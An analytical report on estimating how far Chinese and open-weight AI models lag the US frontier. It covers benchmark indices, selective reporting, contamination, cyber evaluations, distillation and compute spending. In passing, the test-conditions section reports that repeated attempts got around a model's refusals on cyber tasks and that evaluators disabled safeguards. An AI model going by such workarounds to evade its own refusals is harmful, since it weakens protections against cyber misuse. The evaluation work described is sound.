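The lag is calculated daily, so it grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model. In late 2025 the best Chinese model scored 145.3. The US frontier had last been within one point of that score just before the release of o3 raised it to 146.8 on 16 April. By mid-December the lag had reached eight months.

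The maximum lag of 14 months dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4. That model arrived 14 months after GPT-4's launch but only about three months after Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had taken the lead from GPT-4. When one model leads for a year, the lower and upper bounds on the lag are far apart, and the average lag depends on which bound the analyst chose.

Epoch AI reports an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points between open-weight and closed models from 1 January to 28 May 2026. These figures seem inconsistent, because at 14 points a year, 8 points should take almost seven months. Epoch AI compares the 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

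Most of the discrepancy comes from the rule for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up. Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. If an open-weight model beats an earlier closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch AI counts it as having plausibly caught up, so a model can qualify even with a clearly lower score. The 8-point figure is the difference between the best open-weight and best closed scores on each day, with no such allowance. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rose from four months to six, which is much closer to the lag expected from an 8-point gap.

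The one-point tolerance from the US–China calculation would cut the estimated lag of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 from eight months to 4.6. GLM-5.1 came out on 7 April 2026 with a score of 149.94, 0.06 points below GPT-5. Under a strict rule it had not caught up with GPT-5, so its lag was the full eight months since GPT-5's release. With the tolerance, it would count as level with both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, and its lag would run only from the release of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

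Both rules are defensible. The strict one is better for estimating when a capability probably became available, while the 5% rule measures only how far back one must go to find a closed model that was clearly better. The six-month figure seems the better default for someone concerned about misuse, because a model with a one-in-twenty chance of being as good as another has probably not matched it. The seven months for China and the four months for open-weight models are not directly comparable, because they cover different periods, use different tolerances and compare different models.

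It is less clear whether the open-weight lag is shrinking. Epoch AI earlier estimated it at three months and about 7 points for January 2023 to October 2025, so it has grown slightly on the ECI. But NDTV reports that the estimate from Britain's AISI fell to four to seven months, from six to ten months for most of 2025. Both could be right, because AISI tests cyber tasks and the ECI contains few of those.

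### Kimi K3 on two indices

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 led to claims that China had caught up. In Moonshot's own results, it beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8, then seven weeks old, on 30 of 35 benchmarks, and OpenAI's week-old GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. It beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12. scaling01 applied three of the four procedures to the model on two indices:

| Procedure | Artificial Analysis index | Provisional ECI |
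|---|---|---|
| Bracket | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Interpolation | 1.5 months | 5.3 months |
| Trend lines | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |

The choice of index affects the estimated lag more than the choice of procedure does. On both indices, the trend lines give a longer lag than the bracket. This is expected the day after a strong release, because the trend lines average over strong and weak releases. If later Chinese models stay as close as Kimi K3 did, the trend estimate will fall towards the bracket estimate.

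On the ECI, the bracket runs from GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI released on 5 February, to GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. Kimi K3's provisional score of 155.5 was barely above that of GPT-5.3 Codex, so the interpolated estimate is almost at the long end of the bracket, and a small revision to the scores can move it into a different one. In Epoch AI's May scores, GPT-5.3 Codex had 155.9. If that score is right, Kimi K3 had not quite matched GPT-5.3 Codex, and the bracket is 5.3 to 7.1 months, with GPT-5.2 Pro from December 2025 as the lower model.

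An error in the other direction would matter just as much. On Epoch AI's May scores, scaling01's first estimate of 158.3 would have put Kimi K3 between GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, for a lag of between 2.8 and 4.4 months. Lag estimates made in a model's first week should probably be rounded to the nearest month or two at best.

scaling01 also thinks that even the ECI lag is too short. US companies were holding back stronger models, and their longer safety testing could add about another month. The index also ignores how large a model is and how efficiently it reasons, and Kimi K3 was generally less efficient than the US models. The first two points are about dates, and an analyst could correct for them if the companies published when training ended. The third is a reason to measure a different gap, one in capability per unit of computing power.

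### What a forward-looking lag assumes

scaling01's forward-looking lag of 11 months runs from April 2026, when Anthropic launched Mythos Preview with restricted access, to March 2027, when the trend line for Chinese models reaches the ECI of 161 that scaling01 assigned to that model.

The forward-looking lag is about twice as long as the backward-looking one, partly because Mythos Preview was such a large leap. A leap by the leader does not affect the backward-looking lag until the follower gets near the leader's new level. Just after a leap, the backward-looking lag could therefore be most misleading for a government that wants to know how long it has to prepare for a new capability.

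The 11-month estimate depends heavily on which line the analyst extends. scaling01 also fitted lines to individual companies, and these reach 161 on 23 December 2026 for Moonshot and on 31 December for Z.ai, or 8.6 and 8.8 months after Mythos Preview. A country reaches a score when its first developer does, so China cannot first reach 161 in March 2027 if Moonshot gets there in December 2026. The national line rises more slowly than the recent progress of its two fastest companies would suggest. However, the company lines rest on fewer models, and scaling01 chose those two companies because they were the fastest. A reasonable estimate is between eight and 11 months, and closer to eight if the recent pace continues.

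Each of these lines assumes that the follower's pace stays the same. Kimi K3's provisional score is 5.5 points below 161. Moonshot would close that gap in 4.8 months at the 13.8 points a year that scaling01 estimates for it, or in 4.1 months at Z.ai's 16.2 points a year. If Moonshot's pace halved, it would take 9.5 months. Extending the lines further gives contradictory forecasts. Chinese models overtake US ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on the ECI.

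A follower's pace might depend on the gap itself, since it is often easier to repeat a result than to achieve it first. scaling01 found that the Artificial Analysis scores of Moonshot and Z.ai had risen faster than those of US developers since the autumn of 2025, and suggested several explanations. Followers can see from the leader's work which directions are worth pursuing. They can train on the outputs of stronger models (distillation). They may also concentrate on the kinds of task that popular indices test. How the gap changes in future depends on which explanation is right. If distillation is the main cause, for example, a leader that keeps its best model private also slows its followers.

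*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) measures catch-up among 12 developers, using Arena ratings from March 2024 to September 2026 in eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. Each time a developer replaced its top-rated model, the study compared the developer's gain in each category with its previous gap to the best rival in that category. It adjusted for the developer's usual gains in the category and for changes that affected the whole category that quarter. A gap that was 10 points larger went with an extra gain of 4.8 points, a catch-up coefficient of 0.48.

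Random error in the ratings can produce part of such a pattern. If a model's rating is too low by chance, both its gap and the next model's gain look too large. Raman and colleagues corrected for this, and the coefficient fell only from 0.487 to 0.480. In a separate check, they split 116,257 Arena comparisons at random into two halves and calculated ratings from each. Chance alone produced a coefficient of about 0.10, so it is unlikely to explain most of the effect. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers.

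The study's best-supported finding is that developers fix their weak spots. When Raman and colleagues compared categories within the same release, the coefficient rose to 0.95, meaning that where a developer had been unusually weak, its next model made up almost all of the extra deficit. Analysts should account for this when forecasting lag in a single capability. If a follower is much further behind in mathematics than in everything else, extending its mathematics trend in a straight line will probably overestimate the forward-looking lag, provided the follower cares about mathematics.

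The Arena leaderboard is weaker evidence that followers catch up overall. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between its first and tenth models fell by 53%, and the number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew by a factor of 2.4. But as more companies submit models, tenth place will tend to move closer to the top even if no company catches up. The ratings also reflect voters' preferences, which are weak evidence of how well models do hard tasks. Raman and colleagues do not claim that competition on the leaderboard causes the convergence.

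Strong catch-up does not necessarily close a gap. In the theoretical part of the study, gaps disappear if followers' gains stay proportional to their gaps and extra investment eventually brings everyone diminishing returns. The second condition keeps the leader from pulling further and further ahead. The leader's ECI gains show no sign of slowing yet, perhaps because spending has grown fast enough to offset any diminishing returns. Suppose, for illustration, that the leader keeps gaining 3.5 ECI points a quarter and the follower gains 48% of its current gap each quarter. When the gap is 7.3 points, the follower also gains 3.5 points, so the gap stays the same and the follower never takes the lead, although it eventually reaches each of the leader's earlier scores.

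A forward-looking lag should therefore come with the follower's assumed pace and the reason for expecting it. The simplest way is to calculate the lag at the follower's recent pace, at a faster pace that allows for catch-up, and at a slower one that allows for obstacles such as a chip shortage.

### Changes of lead between developers

Estimates for individual companies can also go out of date quickly because the leader keeps changing. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports, using Epoch AI's data, that the lead on the ECI changed 17 times after GPT-4 lost it in February 2024. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. Some of these changes may have been between models from the same company, but an estimate a few months old may well describe a company that no longer leads.

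Releases by OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2026 show how this affects a lag. On 16 April Anthropic released Opus 4.7, with an ECI of 156.2. OpenAI had passed that level with GPT-5.4 Pro 1.4 months earlier, so that was Anthropic's lag. By 27 May, with no better Anthropic model in Epoch AI's table, the lag had grown to 2.7 months. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored 161 to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160, as ProPakistani reported. This put Anthropic at the top for the first time since Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. OpenAI was now behind, and its backward-looking lag started at zero and grew by a day every day until its next strong release.

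The May figure put Anthropic almost three months behind OpenAI, but it may not reflect what Anthropic could build, because it excludes Mythos Preview, a restricted model launched in April. If scaling01's estimate of 161 for that model is right, counting it would have put Anthropic ahead from 7 April, two months before Fable 5 and throughout the period in which the published scores showed it falling behind. When two companies are this close, the decision to count or exclude one restricted model determines which one leads. It has much less effect on the gap between the United States and China, because both companies are American.

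Trend lines do not solve the problem for individual companies. scaling01 estimated that Anthropic's ECI was rising by 25 points a year with Mythos Preview included and by 18.1 without it, so one model accounts for more than a quarter of the slope. With so few models per company, a forecast a year ahead depends mostly on a guess about whether the latest release was typical.

For two leading companies, one company's average lead over a year or more, counting deficits as negative, and the share of days each was ahead are more informative than the lag on a single day. A company that is consistently two months behind can have the same lag on a given day as one that alternates between two months ahead and two months behind.

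## Checking whether the benchmark results can be trusted

Every method of calculating a lag assumes the benchmark scores are accurate, but they may not be. An error distorts the gap only if it affects one side more than the other. If all developers overstated their results by five points, the gap between their scores would still be correct. An analyst who suspects an error should therefore ask which side it favours and how it would show up in the results.

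### Who chose the tests

DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out in April 2026, shows how much the choice of tests can matter. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, it was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI tested it on a different set and found it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI's scores show where the other six months come from:

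| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (software) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
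| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 99% |

DeepSeek's report left out the first three tests. On each of them V4 Pro is 14 to 17 percentage points behind Opus 4.6 and 33 to 39 points behind GPT-5.5. On the other six, which include three nearly saturated mathematics tests, V4 Pro is slightly ahead of Opus 4.6 on average, so CAISI's results on those six agree with DeepSeek's claim.

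A developer can publish accurate results and still mislead readers by publishing only some of them. CAISI ran GPQA-Diamond itself and reproduced DeepSeek's figure, so DeepSeek did not need to report a false score to reach its conclusion. Selective reporting usually favors the developer's own model, so the gap looks too small if the follower chose the tests and too large if the leader did. A model that does clearly worse on the tests its developer left out is a sign of selective reporting.

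CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have dropped a test because V4 Pro did well on it. But it could have picked tests that Chinese models generally do badly on, because it already knew roughly where they were weak. In late 2025 CAISI had evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model nearly matched GPT-5 on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, with 89.3% to GPT-5's 89.8%, but scored only 40% to GPT-5's 73.5% on the cyber test Cybench. An evaluator who wanted to show a long lag would have known to include many cyber tasks, though an evaluator worried about cyberattacks would include them too.

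Outsiders cannot check PortBench because it is private. But the ARC Prize Foundation, not CAISI, built ARC-AGI-2, and CTF-Archive-Diamond is public. V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by about the same amount on all three benchmarks, so the result does not depend on PortBench.

CAISI also belongs to a government that competes with China, which is probably why The Decoder suspects it of a political agenda. Its interests do go beyond capability, since in September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives as US models did. However, it is not obvious whether a US agency would want to overstate the lag to make US companies look better or understate it to justify action against Chinese companies. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), for example, argued for new measures partly because Chinese models were no longer safely six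 months behind in cybersecurity.

Results from other evaluators are a better answer to this objection than guesses about motives. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put V4 Pro about five months behind the frontier on narrow cyber tasks. In a long simulated attack, V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading cyber model even at release. Britain is a US ally, so this check is not fully independent, but both results suggest a lag well above two months.

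The remaining objection is that the gap widens on CAISI's chart but stays roughly steady on the Artificial Analysis index, as The Decoder pointed out. This disagreement about the trend does not rule out an eight-month lag, because a gap can hold steady at eight months. CAISI's later work gives little support to the idea that the gap is widening. In July 2026, CAISI found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 level with a model only six months older. But the July calculation did not include ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's weakest tests, so part of the drop from eight months to six may come from the change of tests. The evidence that V4 Pro lags by about eight months is much better than the evidence that it lags by two, but it does not show that Chinese models are falling further behind.

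### Self-reported scores

Developers also tend to get higher scores than independent evaluators on the same test. *Close, But How Close?* (2026), from the AI safety research programme SPAR, compared 194 cases with both kinds of result. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average, with a 95% interval from 3.5 to 6.6. This gap did not differ significantly between US and Chinese developers (p = 0.29). The result therefore gives no reason to correct only the Chinese scores, although the amount by which the two groups overstate may still differ.

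The main danger is therefore mixing self-reported and independent scores. An analyst who compares a follower's self-reported score with an independent score for the leader will underestimate the gap by about five points. Near the frontier, this could hide the gap altogether, since SPAR's estimates of it range from 1.4% to 6.8% depending on the measure.

Even a developer's honest comparison can suggest very different capability gaps depending on the benchmark. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it published results against Anthropic's Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations could use. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm security flaws, and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. A reader who saw only that result would conclude that Z.ai had caught up.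 But on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, almost 24 points below Mythos 5's 78.0%. Nobody had independently verified these figures.

Results from a single ranking need the same caution. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at a record low of 3% in October 2026. That figure comes from two LiveBench scores, 81.1 and 83.4.

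### Contamination

If a model has seen a test's questions in training, it can recall answers instead of working them out. This contamination raises its score without making it more capable at other tasks. It shrinks the measured gap between developers if it is worse among followers, and widens the gap if it is worse among leaders. A contaminated model should do better on public tests than on comparable private ones.

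One study looked for this pattern by comparing open-weight and closed models on eight private and nine public benchmarks. It measured about 110 separate lags by threshold crossing. Open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. In both groups, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and has grown since. The results for Chinese open-weight models alone were nearly the same from July 2024 onwards.

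Contamination is only one possible reason for the difference of about four months. Developers can also train models on tasks that resemble a public test without using its questions. The private tests also differ in content, because they include all three of the study's reasoning benchmarks, so the longer lag could partly reflect a weakness in reasoning. A better design would compare public and private questions from the same benchmark.

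The researchers list several biases in their own work, most of which make the private lag too long. Some of the "private" tests were not fully private. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, and companies can see the ARC-AGI questions that evaluators send through their APIs. If this raised the scores of closed models, they would have passed thresholds earlier than they should have. Much of the data from 2023 and 2024 is self-reported. The researchers also had to decide which lags to reject because an important model had never taken the test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgements, and the researchers overruled it only to accept lags it had rejected.

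Hosting may matter more. To keep test questions private, evaluators often run Chinese models through third-party companies that promise not to store any data. Mistakes in such a company's setup can make the model perform slightly worse in ways that are hard to detect. Because this happens mainly with private tests, it would lengthen the lag measured on those tests in particular and could look just like contamination. An analyst can check for this by running the same model on several hosts.

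Poor hosting can't be the whole explanation, though, because V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 still did badly on PortBench when CAISI ran them on servers it controlled. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%, although Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. The true lag probably lies between the study's two figures, because public tests are likely to understate it and the known biases in the private tests overstate it.

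Records of what a model wrote while it worked give more direct evidence of contamination. The security firm Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that testers had added to open-source programs. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. In some of these runs, the memorised code gave the model an early clue, and in others it supported a finding the model had already made. Cutting off internet access does not prevent this, because the model has already memorised the code.

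Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, so both sides' scores on such a test are probably too high, and the measured gap could be too large or too small. To find out, an evaluator would have to count how many successes on each side relied on memory, or test both models on new code.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, doubts that contamination or practice explains how well followers do. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than US ones because they want to appear close behind, but he calls it naive to think that they keep up only by overfitting to tests. Open-weight models are far behind on some unusual tests, such as WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, but unexpectedly strong on many others. Private tests do not always favour the leader either. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 beat Opus 4.6 on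 one private set of security scenarios, according to *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, although the set had only ten scenarios.

### Gaps in a particular domain

The overall lag CAISI found for GLM-5.2 was about two months longer than its cyber lag. Someone who used the overall figure to plan for cyberattacks would have expected more time than they had.

The lower end of UK AISI's range of four to seven months comes from 70 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, from technically minded beginner to expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 matched the best models of February 2026 at all four levels. UK AISI treats the seven-month estimate from its simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. A model may also stall in a long attack because it loses track of its plan, even if it has the technical knowledge for the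 next step.

UK AISI's estimate of the cyber lag has fallen since 2025, but GLM-5.2 caught up only with models from February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 followed two months later and made some of the largest jumps UK AISI had seen in cyber tests. In CAISI's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. The leading model can therefore score more than twice as high as a model with a four-month lag. UK AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps.

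Kimi K3 was much weaker in cyber than its general scores suggested. In the joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, it scored 32% on ExploitBench, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 did not reach the test's highest level on any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20. The two institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Kimi K3 was set up for them, and its overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone.

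The size of the gap in such tests also depends on the statistic used. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, whereas the two most capable closed models completed it in six and seven. The gap is large if we compare how reliably the models succeed, but there is no gap if we compare only whether they can succeed at all. Both comparisons matter to a defender facing an attacker who can try many times.

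The overall lag overstated GLM-5.2's cyber lag and understated Kimi K3's, so no standard correction can turn an overall lag into a cyber lag. Estimates of the cyber lag also differ. For GLM-5.3, Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns* reports a US government estimate of about four months, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months. This difference is as large as the one between GLM-5.2's cyber and overall lags, so an analyst should use more than one cyber estimate where possible.

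### Test conditions

The same model can get different scores on the same test. CAISI's own assessment gave GLM-5.2 21.4% (± 0.9 points) on ExploitBench, and the joint assessment a few weeks later gave it 24.4%. CAISI also notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', and suggests that the instructions to the model, the token budget and the scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) may explain this. Such differences matter little if one evaluator tests both models in the same way, but they can create or hide a gap if the scores come from different evaluators.

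A small token budget usually makes the gap look smaller, because stronger models make better use of long runs. In UK AISI's simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. If the budget had run out at that point, the two models would have looked equal. An evaluator can check for this by raising the budget and seeing whether the ranking changes. When UK AISI raised the budget on its narrow tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro still matched the same closed models.

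UK AISI compares models at equal token budgets, but the price of those tokens varies widely. A simulated attack that used the full 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5, a user could make about 70 with V4 Pro. A comparison at equal cost would therefore favour V4 Pro more.

The prompt can affect scores as much as the budget does. For its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asks the model for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without it, scores were 5% to 10% lower. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on OTIS-AIME-2025 with the prompt, so without it the model might have scored about 90% and looked clearly behind GPT-5.5, which scored 100%. Evaluators usually know the leading developers' models better than the followers' models, so poor prompts are more likely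 to overstate the gap than to understate it. UK AISI says it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly because it did not look for the settings that suited them best.

Quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer digits, can also lower a follower's score. It makes the model cheaper to run but sometimes less accurate. CAISI tested an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 instead of the 16-bit original because Z.ai appeared to offer users the 8-bit version. To check for problems, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's results on GPQA-Diamond and the mathematics test AIME 2026. This check is sensible but incomplete, because both tests consist of separate questions, and small errors might do more harm in a long task, where each step depends on the last.

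Safeguards have the opposite effect, making the gap look too small, because they mostly lower the leader's scores. If a US model refuses a cyber task, the refusal counts as a failure even if the model could have done the task. To avoid this, CAISI and UK AISI tested US models with the developers' system-level safeguards switched off, though CAISI did not remove the refusals trained into the models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the cyber tasks. V4 Pro occasionally refused narrow tasks, but a few repeat attempts got around the refusals. Evaluators without special access should report how often each model refused, so that readers can tell refusals from failures.

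Scores without safeguards are right for measuring what US companies can build. Estimating how much an open-weight release helps criminals requires comparing it with US models that have their safeguards on, because criminals can normally use US models only in that form. The open-weight model may therefore be more useful to them even if the US model is much more capable.

### Missing and unreleased models

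When all the leading models score within a few points of 100% on a test, the test is saturated, which makes the gap look smaller and can even reverse it. On the mathematics test SMT 2025, CAISI measured 97.8% for GLM-5.2 and 95.0% for Mythos Preview, even though Mythos Preview scored almost twice as high as GLM-5.2 on PortBench. An analyst should leave a saturated test out of a simple average or replace it with a harder one.

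Missing results can bias the estimated gap in either direction, depending on whose best model went untested. Independent checks are especially rare. SPAR tracked 447 models and 291 benchmarks, or about 130,000 possible combinations, and found both a developer's score and an independent one for only 194. Many of the other combinations would be pointless to test, such as an old model on a new and much harder benchmark. But before averaging results, an analyst should at least list the most important models on each side and mark which benchmarks each has been tested on.

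Most estimates leave out models that a company has built but not released. Their effect on the backward-looking lag depends on which date the analyst counts from. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview for six weeks before its launch, so the choice of date can change the lag by six weeks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had a similar ability to Mythos Preview to build complete attacks on its own. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their result does not flatter their employer. Reuters reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%.

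If GLM-5.3 did roughly match Mythos Preview, the lag was 4.2 months from Anthropic's announcement on 7 April to Z.ai's on 14 August. Z.ai planned to release the model about two weeks later. Counting from Anthropic's first internal use on 24 February to that planned release gives 6.1 months. The choice of dates alone adds almost two months. The longer figure overstates the lag because it compares Anthropic's internal use with Z.ai's public release.

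Announcement dates can also distort the lag. If the leader waits six weeks before announcing a model and the follower waits two, the lag between announcements is four weeks too short. OpenAI's unreleased models are a particular problem, because one of them could have reached the same level before Mythos Preview did, and an analyst would then be measuring the lag from the wrong model. An unreleased model that is stronger than any released one also makes the measured score gap too small.

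### Distillation

Unlike contamination, distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) can make a model more capable at real tasks. The measured gap may then be accurate but still a poor guide to what the trailing developer could do alone. ChinaTalk estimates that the Chinese lag would roughly double if Chinese developers weren't following the leaders closely, which suggests that the measured gap could be much smaller than the gap in independent capability.

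There is evidence that distillation happens, but much less evidence of how much of Chinese progress it explains. The House Committee on Homeland Security says that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of US models. It concludes that much of China's apparent progress depends on distillation. The fraudulent accounts are evidence that developers tried to distill US models, but they do not show how much worse the developers' own models would have been without the data. Tom's Hardware notes that several leading Chinese developers dispute that distillation explains their gains.

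Claims about particular models are weaker still. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. Opus 4.8 came out less than three weeks before GLM-5.2, which left little time to collect its outputs, train on them and test the result.

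Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of using outputs from Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder suggests this could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but badly on cyber ones. Anthropic's filters block advanced cyberattack requests, so training on Claude's answers would give a model many examples of programming but few of hacking.

The explanation is plausible, but weak cyber results could also mean that Moonshot spent less effort on cyber tasks. The explanation also doesn't fit Z.ai's models well. GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cyber than overall, although Graphistry suspected that it was distilled too. GLM 5.1 beat Opus 4.6 on the ten private security scenarios, although it was allegedly distilled from Opus 4.6. If the allegation is true, a distilled model is not always worse than its source on unfamiliar tasks. An uneven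 profile is therefore a reason to investigate distillation, but it is not enough to prove it.

Lambert argues that people focus too much on distillation and too little on reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. The leading US companies pay very large sums for new environments, and followers, often in China, buy them later at a steep discount. Like distillation, this makes followers depend on the leaders, but blocking access to US models would not stop it. An estimate of what Chinese developers could do alone should therefore not assume that distillation is their only help.

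The best test would be whether the gap grows after leading developers restrict access to their models. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that in late November the best US model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model scored 47. But Artificial Analysis had just changed its tests in a way that hurt Chinese models slightly, US companies had released stronger models, and Chinese developers were also losing access to rented chips. To separate these causes, an analyst would need the same Chinese developers' scores on an unchanged set of tests before and after the restrictions, and an estimate of how much computing power those developers had lost.

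## Using investment and computing power as evidence

Investment and computing power figures are harder to game than benchmark results and give some idea of what a developer will be able to build next. But they are indirect evidence because turning money into a better model takes several steps, and at each step some of the money is spent on other things or arrives late.

### From money to a model

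Investors and customers provide the money. The developer, or more often a cloud company that rents to it, spends the money on data centres and chips (capital spending). The developer then runs some of those chips for weeks or months to train a model. The model's training compute is the total number of calculations used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The model's capability depends on both its training compute and how efficiently the developer's methods use that compute.

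Much of the money invested in AI never pays for training. Stanford HAI counted $344.7 billion of private investment in AI companies worldwide in 2025, but only $143.2 billion went to the category that contains model developers and AI infrastructure. Companies also use their chips for other purposes. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), about half of Google's AI computing power goes to its cloud business. By outside estimates, Meta used about half of its AI computing power in mid-2025 to recommend posts and advertisements. Some companies rent their chips to a rival. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed in 2026 to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, so counting chips by owner attributes computing power to xAI that Anthropic uses.

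The delays can add up to years. In September 2025 OpenAI signed a $300 billion contract for computing power with the cloud company Oracle, but Stanford HAI notes that the contract begins in 2027 and runs for five years. New chips also take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, a widely used AI chip from the US company Nvidia, and that perhaps 12 to 16 million of these were running. Once the chips are running, the developer still has to train and test a model on them.

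Spending in a given year is better evidence of the gap one to three years later than of the gap that year. In 2025, private AI investment rose by 160% in the United States and by 32% in China. These increases can have had little effect on the models of 2025, but they should widen the difference in computing power by about 2027 if both countries can buy the chips they want.

Extra funding may not buy China much more computing power, because US export controls restrict sales of the best chips. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei, China's leading source of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that share could be around 1% by 2028. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-speed memory as it could get at home in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. A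 change in US policy could therefore matter more than extra Chinese funding. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

### What the measures count

The usual measures give very different ratios between the two countries:

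| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 |
| AI chips by owner, end of 2025 | over 70% of world total (five companies) | just over 5% | almost 14 |
| AI revenue of leading developers, 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | six companies with about 10% as much | 10 |
| AI chips by location, since 2022 | 72% of world total | about 10% | 7 |
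| Training compute of one leading model, 2025 | GPT-5: 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Qwen3-Max: 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4 |

The investment figures come from Stanford HAI, and the other rows come from Epoch AI. The shares by owner are from *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI describes both training compute figures as speculative.

Even within Stanford HAI's investment data, the US-to-China ratio depends on what is included: it is about 110 for generative AI alone in 2025, but only 5.7 for all private AI investment since 2013. These figures leave out state money. Chinese government guidance funds, which seek both profits and progress on state priorities, put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Stanford HAI reports that US public contracts and grants for AI came to about $20.4 billion between 2013 and 2024. Adding these sums to the totals since 2013 would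 cut the ratio from 5.7 to about 2.5, although the periods do not match and some money may be counted twice.

Private investment figures also exclude what large companies such as Google and Alibaba spend from their own profits. Capital spending figures include some of this. Worldwide capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, with US cloud companies in the lead. But company filings often combine AI with other construction, and they rarely show which developer will use the chips. For China, an analyst may have to estimate spending site by site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, for example, puts the cost of one Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at $6.4 billion.

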